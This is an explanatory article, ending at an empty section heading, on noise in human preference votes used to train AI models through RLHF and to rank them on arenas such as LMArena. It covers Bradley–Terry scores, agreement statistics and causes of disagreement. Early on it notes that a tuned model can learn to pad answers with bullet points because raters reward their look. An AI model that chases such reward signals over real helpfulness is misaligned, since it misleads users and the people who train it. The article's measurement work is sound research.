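# Noise in human preference votes and in the AI model rankings built from them

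## What pairwise votes are used for, and what counts as noise in them

In work on language models, a pairwise comparison is a person's choice between two answers to the same prompt, shown side by side. The choice is called a vote or a preference label. Suppose someone asks two models to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. One model answers in three plain sentences, the other with a page of headings and bullet points, and a reader picks one of them. The prompt and its two answers together form an item. The reader is the annotator, who may be a paid worker, an expert or an anonymous visitor to a website. The record shows which answer the annotator picked, or that they called a tie, but not why. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the format is appealing because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading rubric, and a comparison spares people from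 having to give an absolute score.

Developers use these votes to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages. First, annotators compare pairs of answers. Next, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. Finally, the developer tunes the language model to produce answers that score highly. No person needs to look at the answers after the first stage. If the annotators in the sky example tended to pick the page of bullet points because it looked thorough, the reward model can learn to give answers with bullet points higher scores, and the tuned model will write more of them.

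Pairwise votes are also used to rank models. An arena is a site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and their votes produce a public ranking. The most influential arena began in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was later renamed LMArena, then Arena in January 2026. The two uses overlap because Arena passes some of its visitors' feedback to model developers, as it discloses on its page *How It Works*.

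Voting on Arena works much as it did at the start. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains that a visitor types a prompt, reads two answers, votes, and only then learns which models wrote them, after which the site draws new models for the next response. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are still anonymous count towards the ranking. Since March 2026 the site has also collected votes from people who had not set out to compare models, by turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that these votes began to count on 12 May.

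The scale has changed more than the procedure. Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024. In June 2026, *$100M in eight months*, by Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million visitors a month. Those totals cover images, video, code and much else. Arena's text ranking of 22 November 2026 uses 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

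### One score per model

Nine million votes sound like plenty, but 427 models make 90,951 possible pairs. An even spread would leave about a hundred votes per pair, and the real spread is far from even, because old models retire before new ones arrive. A ranking therefore has to infer how two models compare from their results against others. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model. Its history, which Kovuru and Jannu (2026), in *CoArena*, trace briefly, starts with Ernst Zermelo's work on chess tournaments; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model independently in 1952. It gives each competitor one score, s, and sets

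P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

The logarithm of the odds that A wins equals the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

Arena shows the scores on a scale borrowed from chess. The code from the site's notebook that bryanyzhu (2024), in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, reproduces has a base of 10, a scale of 400 and a starting value of 1,000, which amounts to a rating R = 1,000 + 400 × s / ln 10. In ratings, the formula reads

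P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)),

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. People often call these numbers Elo ratings, after the chess system that updates a score following each game. Strictly, the name has been out of date since December 2023, when LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a switch from running Elo updates to a Bradley–Terry fit because the ratings came out more stable.

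The gaps between leading models look larger in points than in votes. The table gives the win rates the formula implies for three round-number gaps and for three gaps in the November 2026 text ranking.

| Rating gap | Where it occurs | Implied win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | first place (Gemini 4 Carbon) and second | 51.0% |
| 10 | | 51.4% |
| 34 | first place and fifteenth | 54.9% |
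| 50 | | 57.1% |
| 100 | | 64.0% |
| 222 | first place and Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model | 78.2% |

In the last row, the formula predicts that a model small enough to run on a laptop will win more than a fifth of its battles against the best-rated model in the world. Such wins are therefore expected and don't mean the voters failed. A direct count of real votes shows a similar pattern. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the much smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes that were not ties. The smaller model won the other 2,750 or so. In a sample this large, luck shifts the percentage by about one point in either direction, so the smaller model really does win about a third of the time.

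The weaker model sometimes writes the better answer, so it would be a mistake to read those 2,750 votes as errors. If every reader agreed on which answer was better for each of 100 prompts, and the larger model wrote the better answer to 64 of them, its win rate would be 64% and the votes would contain no noise.

Bakshi and colleagues note that most reward models use the same Bradley–Terry formula as arenas, but score a single answer to a given prompt, whereas an arena scores a model across all prompts. A reward model's prediction of 64% therefore means that votes on one pair of answers to one prompt would split 64 to 36. Variation between prompts can't explain that split, so it must come from something about the people or the circumstances.

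### Five things that go by the name of noise

Some votes don't reflect the voter's own preference, for example when a visitor clicks without reading or a worker misunderstands the instructions. The flip rate, ε, is the probability that an error reverses a vote. If the true win rate is one half plus δ, the observed win rate will be one half plus (1 − 2ε)δ. With ε at 10%, a true win rate of 70% appears as 66%, and a gap of 147 rating points appears as 115. If the flip rate is the same for every pair of models, the gaps shrink but no pair changes order. People who vote at random have an ε of one half, so their votes only pull the observed win rates toward one half. The same is true of someone who always clicks on the left, provided the site assigns sides at random. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns because it considers those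 votes arbitrary.

A careful reader may also give a different answer on another day. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when an interviewer asked them the same political question months apart. They distinguish people who have no view and answer only because they have to from people who have a weak view that depends on what comes to mind, and who pick answer A in, say, three contexts out of four. The two look much alike in the data, but the second pattern is a usable measurement of a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be defensible.

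Such inconsistency may not cancel out over many votes. In the two datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, filtering out the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Those were ratings, not pairwise votes, and the filter may also have removed people with a distinct outlook, so the figure is not a clean measure of error. It is still evidence against treating inconsistency as harmless. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises a related possibility, that working conditions affect a rater's state and therefore their labels. If a long shift tires a whole team in the same way, their errors will be skewed in the same direction and will not cancel out.

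Voters also disagree because they want different things. In the sky example, one reader may be a parent who needs three sentences at bedtime and another a teacher preparing a lesson. They would disagree every time, even though each would vote consistently. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) points out that such votes are usually assumed to be noisy readings of one true preference. Often there is no single true preference. People may also understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. These two will also disagree consistently, but a clearer instruction might lead them to agree, which it would not do for the parent and the teacher.

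Whether labelling errors seem to come mainly from the items or the annotators depends partly on which disagreements count as errors. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, showed this with 500 items from a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled every item and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, they judged the pooled labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the error rate varied more across items than across annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the log-odds scale. When they counted only labels that annotators later rejected as unsound when judging their own work, the standard deviation fell to 0.05 across items and rose to 1.19 across annotators. Both results come from the same labels, though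 four people are too few to establish how much annotators vary in general.

Repeating a comparison does not remove a bias that many voters share, so extra votes only make the wrong result look more certain. In the battles that began as ordinary chats, Arena found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. It added a term for each effect to the Bradley–Terry fit. The length and layout of an answer are harder to classify. Arena treats length, headings and lists as confounders in its style-controlled ranking, but concedes that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. This seems right, because length is a bias when readers pick the longer answer for looking impressive, but part of what they were asked to judge when they pick it for telling them more.

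Finally, chance error affects the total rather than any individual vote. It remains even if every voter is attentive, consistent and unbiased, because the voters and their prompts are only a sample. For a win rate p from n independent votes, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Near an even split, this is about 5 percentage points for 100 votes and 0.5 percentage points for 10,000.

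### One result, three explanations

Suppose 100 people vote on the sky item, 60 for the short answer and 40 for the long one. Careless voting could produce this split if 20 people read both answers and all preferred the short one, while the other 80 clicked at random and split 40 to 40. Differences in taste could also produce it, if 60 people firmly prefer short explanations and 40 firmly prefer long ones. Chance could too, if the public is evenly divided and these 100 people happened to lean one way. When the public is evenly divided, about 6% of samples of 100 people split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40, in either direction.

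More votes would identify the cause only if it was chance. With 10,000 new voters, the share for the short answer would then drop to within about a point of 50%. Under careless voting or differing taste, it would stay near 60%, with a reassuringly narrow confidence interval. A second vote from the same people would distinguish those two causes. All 100 voters would repeat their choices if they had firm but differing tastes, whereas only about 60 would if the cause was careless voting, because the 20 who read the answers would choose the same one again and about half of the 80 who clicked at random would do so by luck.

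Each cause of disagreement needs a different remedy. If the cause is careless voting, the collector should find the 80 and drop them, which leaves a unanimous vote for the short answer. If the cause is a difference in taste, the collector should keep both groups, record who they are or what they needed, and report the split or model it. Treating the 40 as mistaken would make a divided public look unanimous and train a model that serves the teachers badly. If the cause is chance, only more votes help, because neither cleaning nor grouping the existing ones reduces it.

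Most collections lack a second vote on the same comparison. A visitor to Arena typically judges their own prompt once. Training data often has the same limitation. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) observes that the major public preference datasets either took one annotator's label for each item or merged several into a single consensus label. Neither kind of label records a 60 to 40 split against the longer answer. When the label comes from one annotator, the reward model is trained on a single vote, which has a 40% chance of favoring the longer answer.

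## Measuring how noisy the labels are

A collector can measure noise by giving the same item to several people, or by giving it to the same person again later. The sky example shows why it is useful to do both. Sixty of its 100 voters chose the short answer, so two voters picked at random agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, whether the split came from careless clicking or from firm differences in taste. Only a second vote from the same people can separate these causes, because differences in taste between people don't affect whether each person repeats their own vote. Neither test can detect a bias that everybody shares. If all readers are swayed by length, for example, they will agree with one another and choose the longer answer again later.

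### Agreement rates and the correction for chance

The raw agreement rate is the share of items on which two judgments match. With more than two annotators per item, it is the average over all pairs of annotators. If three people choose between two answers, a unanimous item scores 1 and a two-to-one split scores one third, because only one of the three pairs matches.

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected human preference votes on 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. At least three experts from a pool of 16 read each pair and picked a winner, with no ties allowed. The experts were unanimous on 57.8% of the pairs, and two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time.

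Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so 71.4% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, rescales agreement so that chance scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement two annotators would reach if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. p_e equals the product of the two annotators' shares for each label, summed over all labels. Fleiss' kappa extends this to three or more annotators by pooling all their labels into one set of proportions. In the study of research reports, the interface randomised the sides, so each label should take about half the votes and p_e should be about 0.5. Kappa is then (0.714 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.428, which matches the Fleiss value Lv and colleagues report.

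Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can be calculated even when some annotators did not see every item, and the analyst can decide how much each kind of disagreement counts, so "much better" against "slightly better" can count less than a vote for the opposite answer. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose alpha for both reasons in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, because their eight annotators each rated only part of the material and used a five-point scale. With two options and no missing votes, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are almost the same.

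All these corrections are unreliable when nearly every label is the same. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a model should use what it remembers about a user, had two annotators check whether 200 pairs of test situations met a design requirement. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, yet kappa was 0, because the formula for expected chance agreement also gives 99.5%. On a different question, the two agreed on all 400 items using only one label, which left kappa undefined because its formula then divides zero by zero.

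This problem mostly doesn't affect preference votes if the labels are "left" and "right" and the site assigns sides at random, but it returns if the analyst relabels the votes by model. Suppose one model wins 90% of the votes against a weak rival, and two annotators agree on 86% of the items. Kappa is 0.72 with left and right as labels, but it falls to 0.22 with the models' names as labels, because chance agreement rises to 82%. The votes are the same in both cases, so kappa is hard to interpret unless it is reported with the labels and the raw agreement rate.

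Ties cause more trouble in practice. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judged 720 items from an Anthropic dataset, with two people judging each item. They could pick either answer or neither, and a fifth of all labels were "no preference". The paper gives a strict agreement rate, which requires the same label, and a soft one, which also counts any item where at least one person had no preference. Those two rates and the share of ties imply that the annotators picked the same answer on about 50% of items and opposite answers on 19%. Both had no preference on 9%, and only one did on the remaining 22%.

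| Rule for ties, applied to the same votes | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| A tie is a third label, and only exact matches count | 59% |
| Half credit when one person calls a tie | 70% |
| Drop every item on which anyone called a tie | about 72% |
| A tie agrees with everything | 81% |

People voting at random in the same proportions would score 36% under the strictest rule and 68% under the most lenient, so the 81% under the most lenient rule is no better than the 59% under the strictest.

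Agreement can also look high on scales with more steps if ratings one point apart count as agreement. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, annotators rated the similarity of two answers, not their preference between them, on a familiar five-point scale. Their ratings fell within one point of each other in 78% to 84% of comparisons, depending on the question, but alpha ranged from only 0.33 to 0.61. Raters who chose at random among 2, 3 and 4 would land within one point of each other 78% of the time.

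Measured agreement also depends on whether the analyst computes it before or after cleaning the data. Dsouza and Kovatchev combined side and strength into a five-step scale and set aside the 13% of items on which two annotators differed by three or four steps. Weighted kappa, which penalises larger gaps more heavily, rose from 0.43 to 0.72, and they describe the remaining data as high quality. But removing the largest disagreements raises an agreement statistic regardless of the labels' quality, so the figure that describes the voters is the original 0.43.

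### From agreement to a flip rate

Under strong assumptions, an agreement rate converts into the flip rate ε. Suppose that every item has one answer that an error-free voter would choose, and that each voter reverses it with the same probability, independently of the other voters and of the item. Two voters then match if neither errs or if both do:

agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Solving for ε gives

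ε = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, cite two agreement rates from 2022. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers about 63% of the time, and the people who labelled training data for OpenAI agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. Agreement of 63% implies an ε of about 25%, 72.6% implies about 16%, and the 71.4% among the experts reading research reports implies 17%.

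When voters use the two labels equally often, kappa equals (1 − 2ε)². Voting errors therefore shrink a preference margin to its true size times the square root of kappa. With a kappa of 0.43, that factor is 0.66, so a true win rate of 70% would show up as 63%.

Real votes break the formula's assumptions in several ways. The most obvious is that voters have different tastes, which the formula counts as noise. In the sky example, it turns 52% agreement into an ε of 40%, even if all 100 voters know exactly what they like. Shared errors make the estimate too low instead. If two annotators always choose the longer answer, they agree every time and the formula gives an ε of zero, however many of their choices are wrong.

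Annotators may also differ in skill. In that case the relation becomes

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂),

which has many solutions. The 25% for Anthropic assumes that researchers and crowd workers erred equally often. If the researchers' flip rate was 10%, the crowd workers' was about 34%.

Differences between items are harder to detect. An agreement rate of 71.4% could mean a 17% chance of error on every pair of reports. It could equally mean that 43% of the pairs were so clear that nobody erred and the other 57% were coin tosses, which would make the average error rate 29%. As long as no item is worse than a coin toss, the average error rate must lie between the formula's answer (17%) and the disagreement rate (29%), and agreement alone cannot narrow that range.

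A third vote per item does not help distinguish the two accounts. With two options, the pairwise agreement rate determines the share of unanimous trios, so both accounts predict 57%, close to the 57.8% the experts produced. Ten votes per item would distinguish them, because about 15% of items would be unanimous under equal errors and 43% under the mixture. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), a comparison of AI answers with real ones from an online platform, had 100 annotators each judge the same 400 pairs. That design measures the split on every item directly but requires 40,000 assignments.

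Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on their labels, and conclude that their best system, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. But their test labels are majority votes, not single votes, so the ceiling depends on where the disagreement comes from. If each vote had the same 17% chance of error on every pair, a model that always identified the better report would match a majority of three experts 92% of the time. The ceiling is 71% only if all the disagreement comes from pairs on which the experts choose at random. The true ceiling is probably somewhere between the two, which leaves more room for improvement than Lv and colleagues allow.

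### Asking the same person again

Repeat tests of preference votes are rare and small. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared chatbot answers written with and without access to a user's stored memories, and asked those users which they preferred. Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 comparisons again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75 (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called the answer "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

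These numbers are too imprecise to show that weak preferences are less stable, though it makes sense that they would be. The 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, even before allowing for all the votes coming from only ten people. The overall rate is also uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 57% to 79%. The paper still relied on the result to exclude the "slightly better" votes when testing its reward model.

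The chatbot users repeated their own answers 68.0% of the time, which is less often than the experts reading reports agreed with one another. Much of this gap comes from the difference in scales. The experts had to pick a side, but the chatbot users could answer "about the same", and switching to that answer in the repeat session counted as a change. Ties made up 18% of the answers in the main data. If they were as common in the repeat session, more than half of the 24 changes were switches to a tie and only about ten were reversals. The repeat rate among comparisons with a clear choice both times would then be about 83%, which converts to a flip rate of 9%, compared with 20% if every change counts as an error.

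Larger tests of consistency exist, but none had people cast the same vote twice. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100, for cases where one person had scored nearly identical material more than once. Of 683 such pairs, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. In 44 of those 136, the prompt and answer were exactly the same. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The 44 cases show that a person's scores for identical text can differ widely, but not how often this happens, because all 44 come from the pairs already found to differ by at least 15 points.

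In the same dataset, the inconsistency rate depends on whether it is calculated per pair or per annotator. It is 20% across all pairs, but Ghafouri and colleagues put the median annotator's rate at 56%. Both can be true only if a minority of annotators supplied most of the pairs and scored them consistently. A collector needs the rate per pair to estimate how many labels are unstable, and the rate per annotator to estimate how many people are. An annotator's rate is unreliable if it is based on only two or three repeats.

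Dsouza and Kovatchev came closer to a large repeat test of preferences, but they changed the format between sessions. The same annotators chose between two answers and rated each answer separately from 1 to 5, at a different time and in a different order. Annotators' ratings contradicted their own choices on 12% of items. Two different annotators contradicted each other on 19% of items when choosing and 14% when rating. Changing the question therefore produced nearly as many contradictions as changing the annotator, so a repeat test meant to measure error should keep the question and scale the same.

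The gap between sessions also matters, because people may remember what they chose. Qiu and colleagues repeated three pairs for each annotator within a session, with at least 12 other items in between and the positions of the two answers swapped. Depending on the question, annotators gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, and never moved by more than one point. Swapping the answers helps because someone who always favours the left side will contradict themselves. But annotators may still remember a pair after a dozen other items, so three days is the safer interval.

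### Why the published figures do not form a league table

The recent figures come from designs with little in common.

| Study | Who judged what | Options | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | two students per item, chatbot answers | either answer, or no preference | 59% | weighted kappa 0.40 |
| Lv and colleagues | three experts per item, research reports | either report | 71.4% | Fleiss' kappa 0.43 |
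| *Ideation Arena* | two or more experts per item, research ideas | either idea, tie, both bad | 56.8% | alpha 0.61 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | the same person after three days, chatbot answers | five-point scale | 68.0% | none |

In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 105 computer science researchers compare research ideas generated by AI systems. At least two of them judged each of 3,888 battles. Their raw agreement was lower than that of the experts reading reports (56.8% against 71.4%), but their agreement after correction for chance was higher (0.61 against 0.43).

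The reversal comes from the treatment of ties. Chen and colleagues count both "tie" and "both bad" as half a vote for each side. If 56.8% is how often two experts gave the same verdict (win, tie or loss), an alpha that treated every mismatch alike could not exceed 0.35. In that case, the published alpha of 0.61 must include partial credit when one expert calls a tie and the other names a winner. That is a reasonable choice, but kappa for a forced choice, where ties are not allowed, includes no such credit, so the two coefficients measure different things.

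Agreement also depends on which items are compared. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question, because an obvious winner would teach a model little. This lowers agreement. Their procedure also raises it by requiring experts to match at least 80% of the agreed answers on 20 practice pairs before starting, and by giving them a fixed order of priorities for close calls. Even with the same experts and rules, kappa ranged from 0.35 on the arts to 0.50 on law and regulation, or about 67% to 75% raw agreement. That gap is wider than the differences between many published studies.

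Clear criteria can push agreement higher still. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared 100 pairs under a written protocol with four criteria and four possible labels, two of them kinds of tie. All three chose the same label on 70 pairs, and each chose a different one on only five. Raw agreement was 78%, just 7 points above the experts reading reports, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.71. The gap in kappa is larger because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is 25% when four labels are used roughly equally and 50% when two are.

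These obstacles also apply to the figures from 2022. Anthropic's 63% and OpenAI's 72.6% differ by about 10 points, which is less than the range produced by changing only the tie rule on one set of votes. The Anthropic figure also compares two different groups of people, so the gap is not evidence that OpenAI's labellers were more careful. A study can make its result easier to compare by publishing four counts: how often two annotators chose the same answer, chose opposite answers, both called a tie, or split between a tie and a choice. Readers can then apply the tie rule they need. Comparing two groups of annotators still requires giving them the same items.

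### Averages that repeat when single votes do not

A ranking does not need every vote to be reliable, only the averages. Split-half reliability measures this. The analyst divides the data at random into two halves, computes the scores separately in each, and correlates them. Each half has only half the data, so the correlation r understates the reliability of the full set. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that:

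reliability of the full set = 2r / (1 + r)

A made-up case shows how win rates can be repeatable even when single votes are very noisy. Suppose model A writes the better answer to 70% of prompts, but voters have a flip rate of 40%. Two people judging the same item agree only 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. Model A still wins 54% of the votes. If 10,000 votes are split into two halves, each half gives a win rate within about a point and a half of 54%, so both almost certainly put A ahead. But both halves also understate A's lead, showing a true gap of 147 rating points as about 28.

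In *Ideation Arena*, experts agreed on little more than half of their verdicts, yet the ranking of 24 systems was stable when Chen and colleagues recomputed it 200 times, each time from a random half of the annotators. The recomputed rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.980 with the full ranking. This somewhat overstates the reliability, because the full data includes each half. If the two halves are equally noisy, the corresponding correlation between them is about 0.92, which is still high given how often the experts disagreed.

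*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a proper split-half test on the narrower question of where in a chatbot's answer people would rather see an advertisement. The study placed the same advertisement at four positions in each of 258 answers, collected one vote per comparison on each question, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model with ties. Over 100 random splits, the corrected reliability for overall preference was 0.975 when the advertisement carried a label and 0.966 when it did not. Individual votes were much harder to predict. Even a model trained on part of the data matched only 51% of the remaining votes when the advertisement was labelled and 56% when it was not, with three options to choose from. Some of that shortfall may be due to the model, but with one vote per comparison, there is no human agreement rate to compare with its accuracy.

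The 0.975 is a correlation between two sets of only four scores, which is an easier test than keeping dozens of close competitors in order. Ai and colleagues also divided the data by conversation rather than by annotator, so the same 12 people, with any taste or bias they shared, could contribute to both halves. This split tests whether the result holds for new prompts, but testing whether it holds for new people would require different annotators in each half.

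## Finding which comparisons people disagree on, and why

An average agreement rate, such as the experts' 71.4% on research reports, doesn't show whether people disagree a little about every item or a lot about some. For example, a rate of 73%, close to the figure for OpenAI's labellers, could mean that opinion splits 84 to 16 on every item, or that people are unanimous on 46% of items and choose at random on the other 54%.

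The difference matters to anyone who trains on majority labels from panels of three. If every item splits 84 to 16, a second panel would confirm 87% of the first panel's labels. If 54% of the items split evenly, it would confirm only 73%, and every changed label would be on one of those evenly split items.

### The spread of disagreement across items

Telling whether disagreement is concentrated on some items or spread evenly across them takes at least four votes per item. For each item, let p be the share of people who prefer the left-hand answer, and let q = p(1 − p), which is zero when everyone agrees and 0.25 when opinion is evenly divided. Two voters disagree with probability 2q, and three voters are not unanimous with probability 3q, so both rates depend only on the average of q across items. Four voters split 2–2 with probability 6q², and for a given average of q, the average of q²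 is higher when q varies more between items. More 2–2 splits than expected if q were the same for every item therefore suggest that disagreement is concentrated on some items.

| Spread of opinion (73% agreement in every row) | 4–0 | 3–1 | 2–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item splits 84 to 16 | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| Smooth spread (beta-binomial, a = 0.59) | 51% | 33% | 15% |
| 46% unanimous, 54% coin flips | 53% | 27% | 20% |

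About 100 items with four votes each would usually be enough to distinguish 11% from 20%. With ten votes each, about 20 items would be enough, because the share of unanimous items is then 17% in the top row and 46% in the bottom row. That halves the total number of votes. *SpeechCritic* (2026), a study of preferences between speech recordings, made a sensible compromise by collecting three votes on most comparisons and 20 votes each on 30 comparisons, to check whether three-person majorities hold up with more votes. Twenty votes can usually distinguish even a single item that splits 84 to 16 from a coin flip. The 84-to-16 item gives one side at least 15 votes 91% of the time, while a coin flip does so only 4% of the time.

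Real collections probably lie between the two extremes, and a beta-binomial model describes that middle ground. It treats each item's p as a draw from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and the votes on the item as independent draws with that p. If the site assigns sides at random, the curve is symmetrical and has a single parameter, a. The probability that k of n votes go to the left is

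P(k) = C(n, k) × B(k + a, n − k + a) / B(a, a),

where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose k votes from n and B is the beta function. The analyst picks the a that makes the observed splits most likely. When a is below 1, most items sit near unanimity; when it is above 1, they gather around an even split. Agreement of 73% corresponds to an a of about 0.59, and the fitted curve then implies that 14% of items would split more evenly than 60 to 40.

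That 14% comes largely from the assumed shape of the curve. In the symmetrical model, agreement equals (a + 1)/(2a + 1), so the agreement rate alone determines a. To check that shape, the analyst still has to compare the predicted splits with the real ones. If far more than 15% of items split 2–2, the collection probably contains a separate group of toss-ups, and a model that includes an explicit share of them will fit better. A figure near 11% suggests that the rate of dissent is similar on every item.

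Publishing the number of items at each level of agreement lets readers run this check. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), for example, reports that all five annotators gave the same label on about 25% of its items. It also found that a model judge matched the winning human label much more often where the annotators agreed, a difference that an average over all items would have hidden.

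### What predicts disagreement

People agree more on some topics than on others. Among the research reports that Lv and colleagues studied, kappa was 0.50 for law and 0.48 for science and technology, but only 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. The researchers attribute the pattern to some subjects being easier to verify than others. But experts disagreed on about a quarter of the law pairs and a third of the arts pairs, so most of the disagreement about the arts would remain if they were as clear-cut as law. The gap in quality between the two models may predict disagreement even less well than topic does. In Jha's *Whose Gold?* (2026), experts and crowd workers differed about as often when the models were far apart in quality as when they were close.

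The strength of other people's preferences is more informative. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset from Nvidia. It held out one annotator's vote on items where all the others had chosen the same answer, then checked whether the held-out vote matched theirs. A match was more likely when the others' preferences were strong. The test excluded items on which the other annotators disagreed, so it doesn't show how to interpret preference strength on those items.

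Reading behaviour gives a weaker signal. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people compared pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset, with three people judging each of 1,000 items. The researchers blurred the text except where the reader held the mouse, so they could record what people read and for how long. Agreement was low (alpha = 0.25). Annotators who agreed with one another were more likely to have reread something, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers. Those who disagreed also read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315) and took a slightly longer path through the page. Agreement was unrelated to how much of the text people read.

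These differences are too small to flag individual votes. The gap in path length, for instance, is about a seventh of a standard deviation. But the pattern is a clue to why people disagree, because a reader who keeps switching between two answers is more likely to be undecided than to have a firm taste that differs from other people's.

Voters' backgrounds matter too, at least for judgments of harm. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts, giving 15,000 ratings in total. Traits such as education and experience of toxic content, together with the content of the prompt, helped explain who disagreed with whom. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed the same ratings and found that such traits barely predicted how inconsistent a person's ratings were. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to reflect lasting differences between people, while the inconsistency seems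 to have some other source.

### Ten causes in the answers themselves

In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues read the pairs of answers that divided annotators to find out why they disagreed. They used two datasets whose individual votes they could obtain. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, so the preference is the difference between the two scores. A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2 24% did.

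The researchers based their list of causes on 100 items with diverging preferences from each dataset. Three of them then labelled 50 new items from each dataset, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
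| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because one item can have several causes. Length was the most common cause in both datasets. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long. Underspecified tasks were another cause. In one, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person, and the other imitated its command line. HelpSteer2 has zeros because it contains hardly any refusals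 for people to disagree about, which shows how much the mix of causes depends on the prompts.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences, rather than annotators' errors, cause most disagreements, but their evidence is too weak to show this. They inferred the causes from the texts, without asking the voters, and examined only items on which people disagreed. Most pairs of answers differ in length, even when everyone agrees on which is better, so the 38% needs to be compared with the figure for those pairs. The row for errors covers mistakes in the answers, not mistakes by the voters, because the text can't show whether someone clicked carelessly. Voter errors alone could also produce the 39%. Ignoring ties and strength of preference, if each vote had a 12% chance of being flipped, 39% of items with four votes would have at least one dissenting vote.

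Strong votes on both sides are better evidence of real differences in taste. Of the 178 diverging items in a MultiPref test set, 74 had strong preferences on both sides, as did 69 of 147 in HelpSteer2. An attentive voter with a weak preference would rarely choose "significantly better" for an answer that others strongly rejected, but someone clicking at random might, so these counts still need to be confirmed by a repeat test.

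### Error, taste or no preference at all

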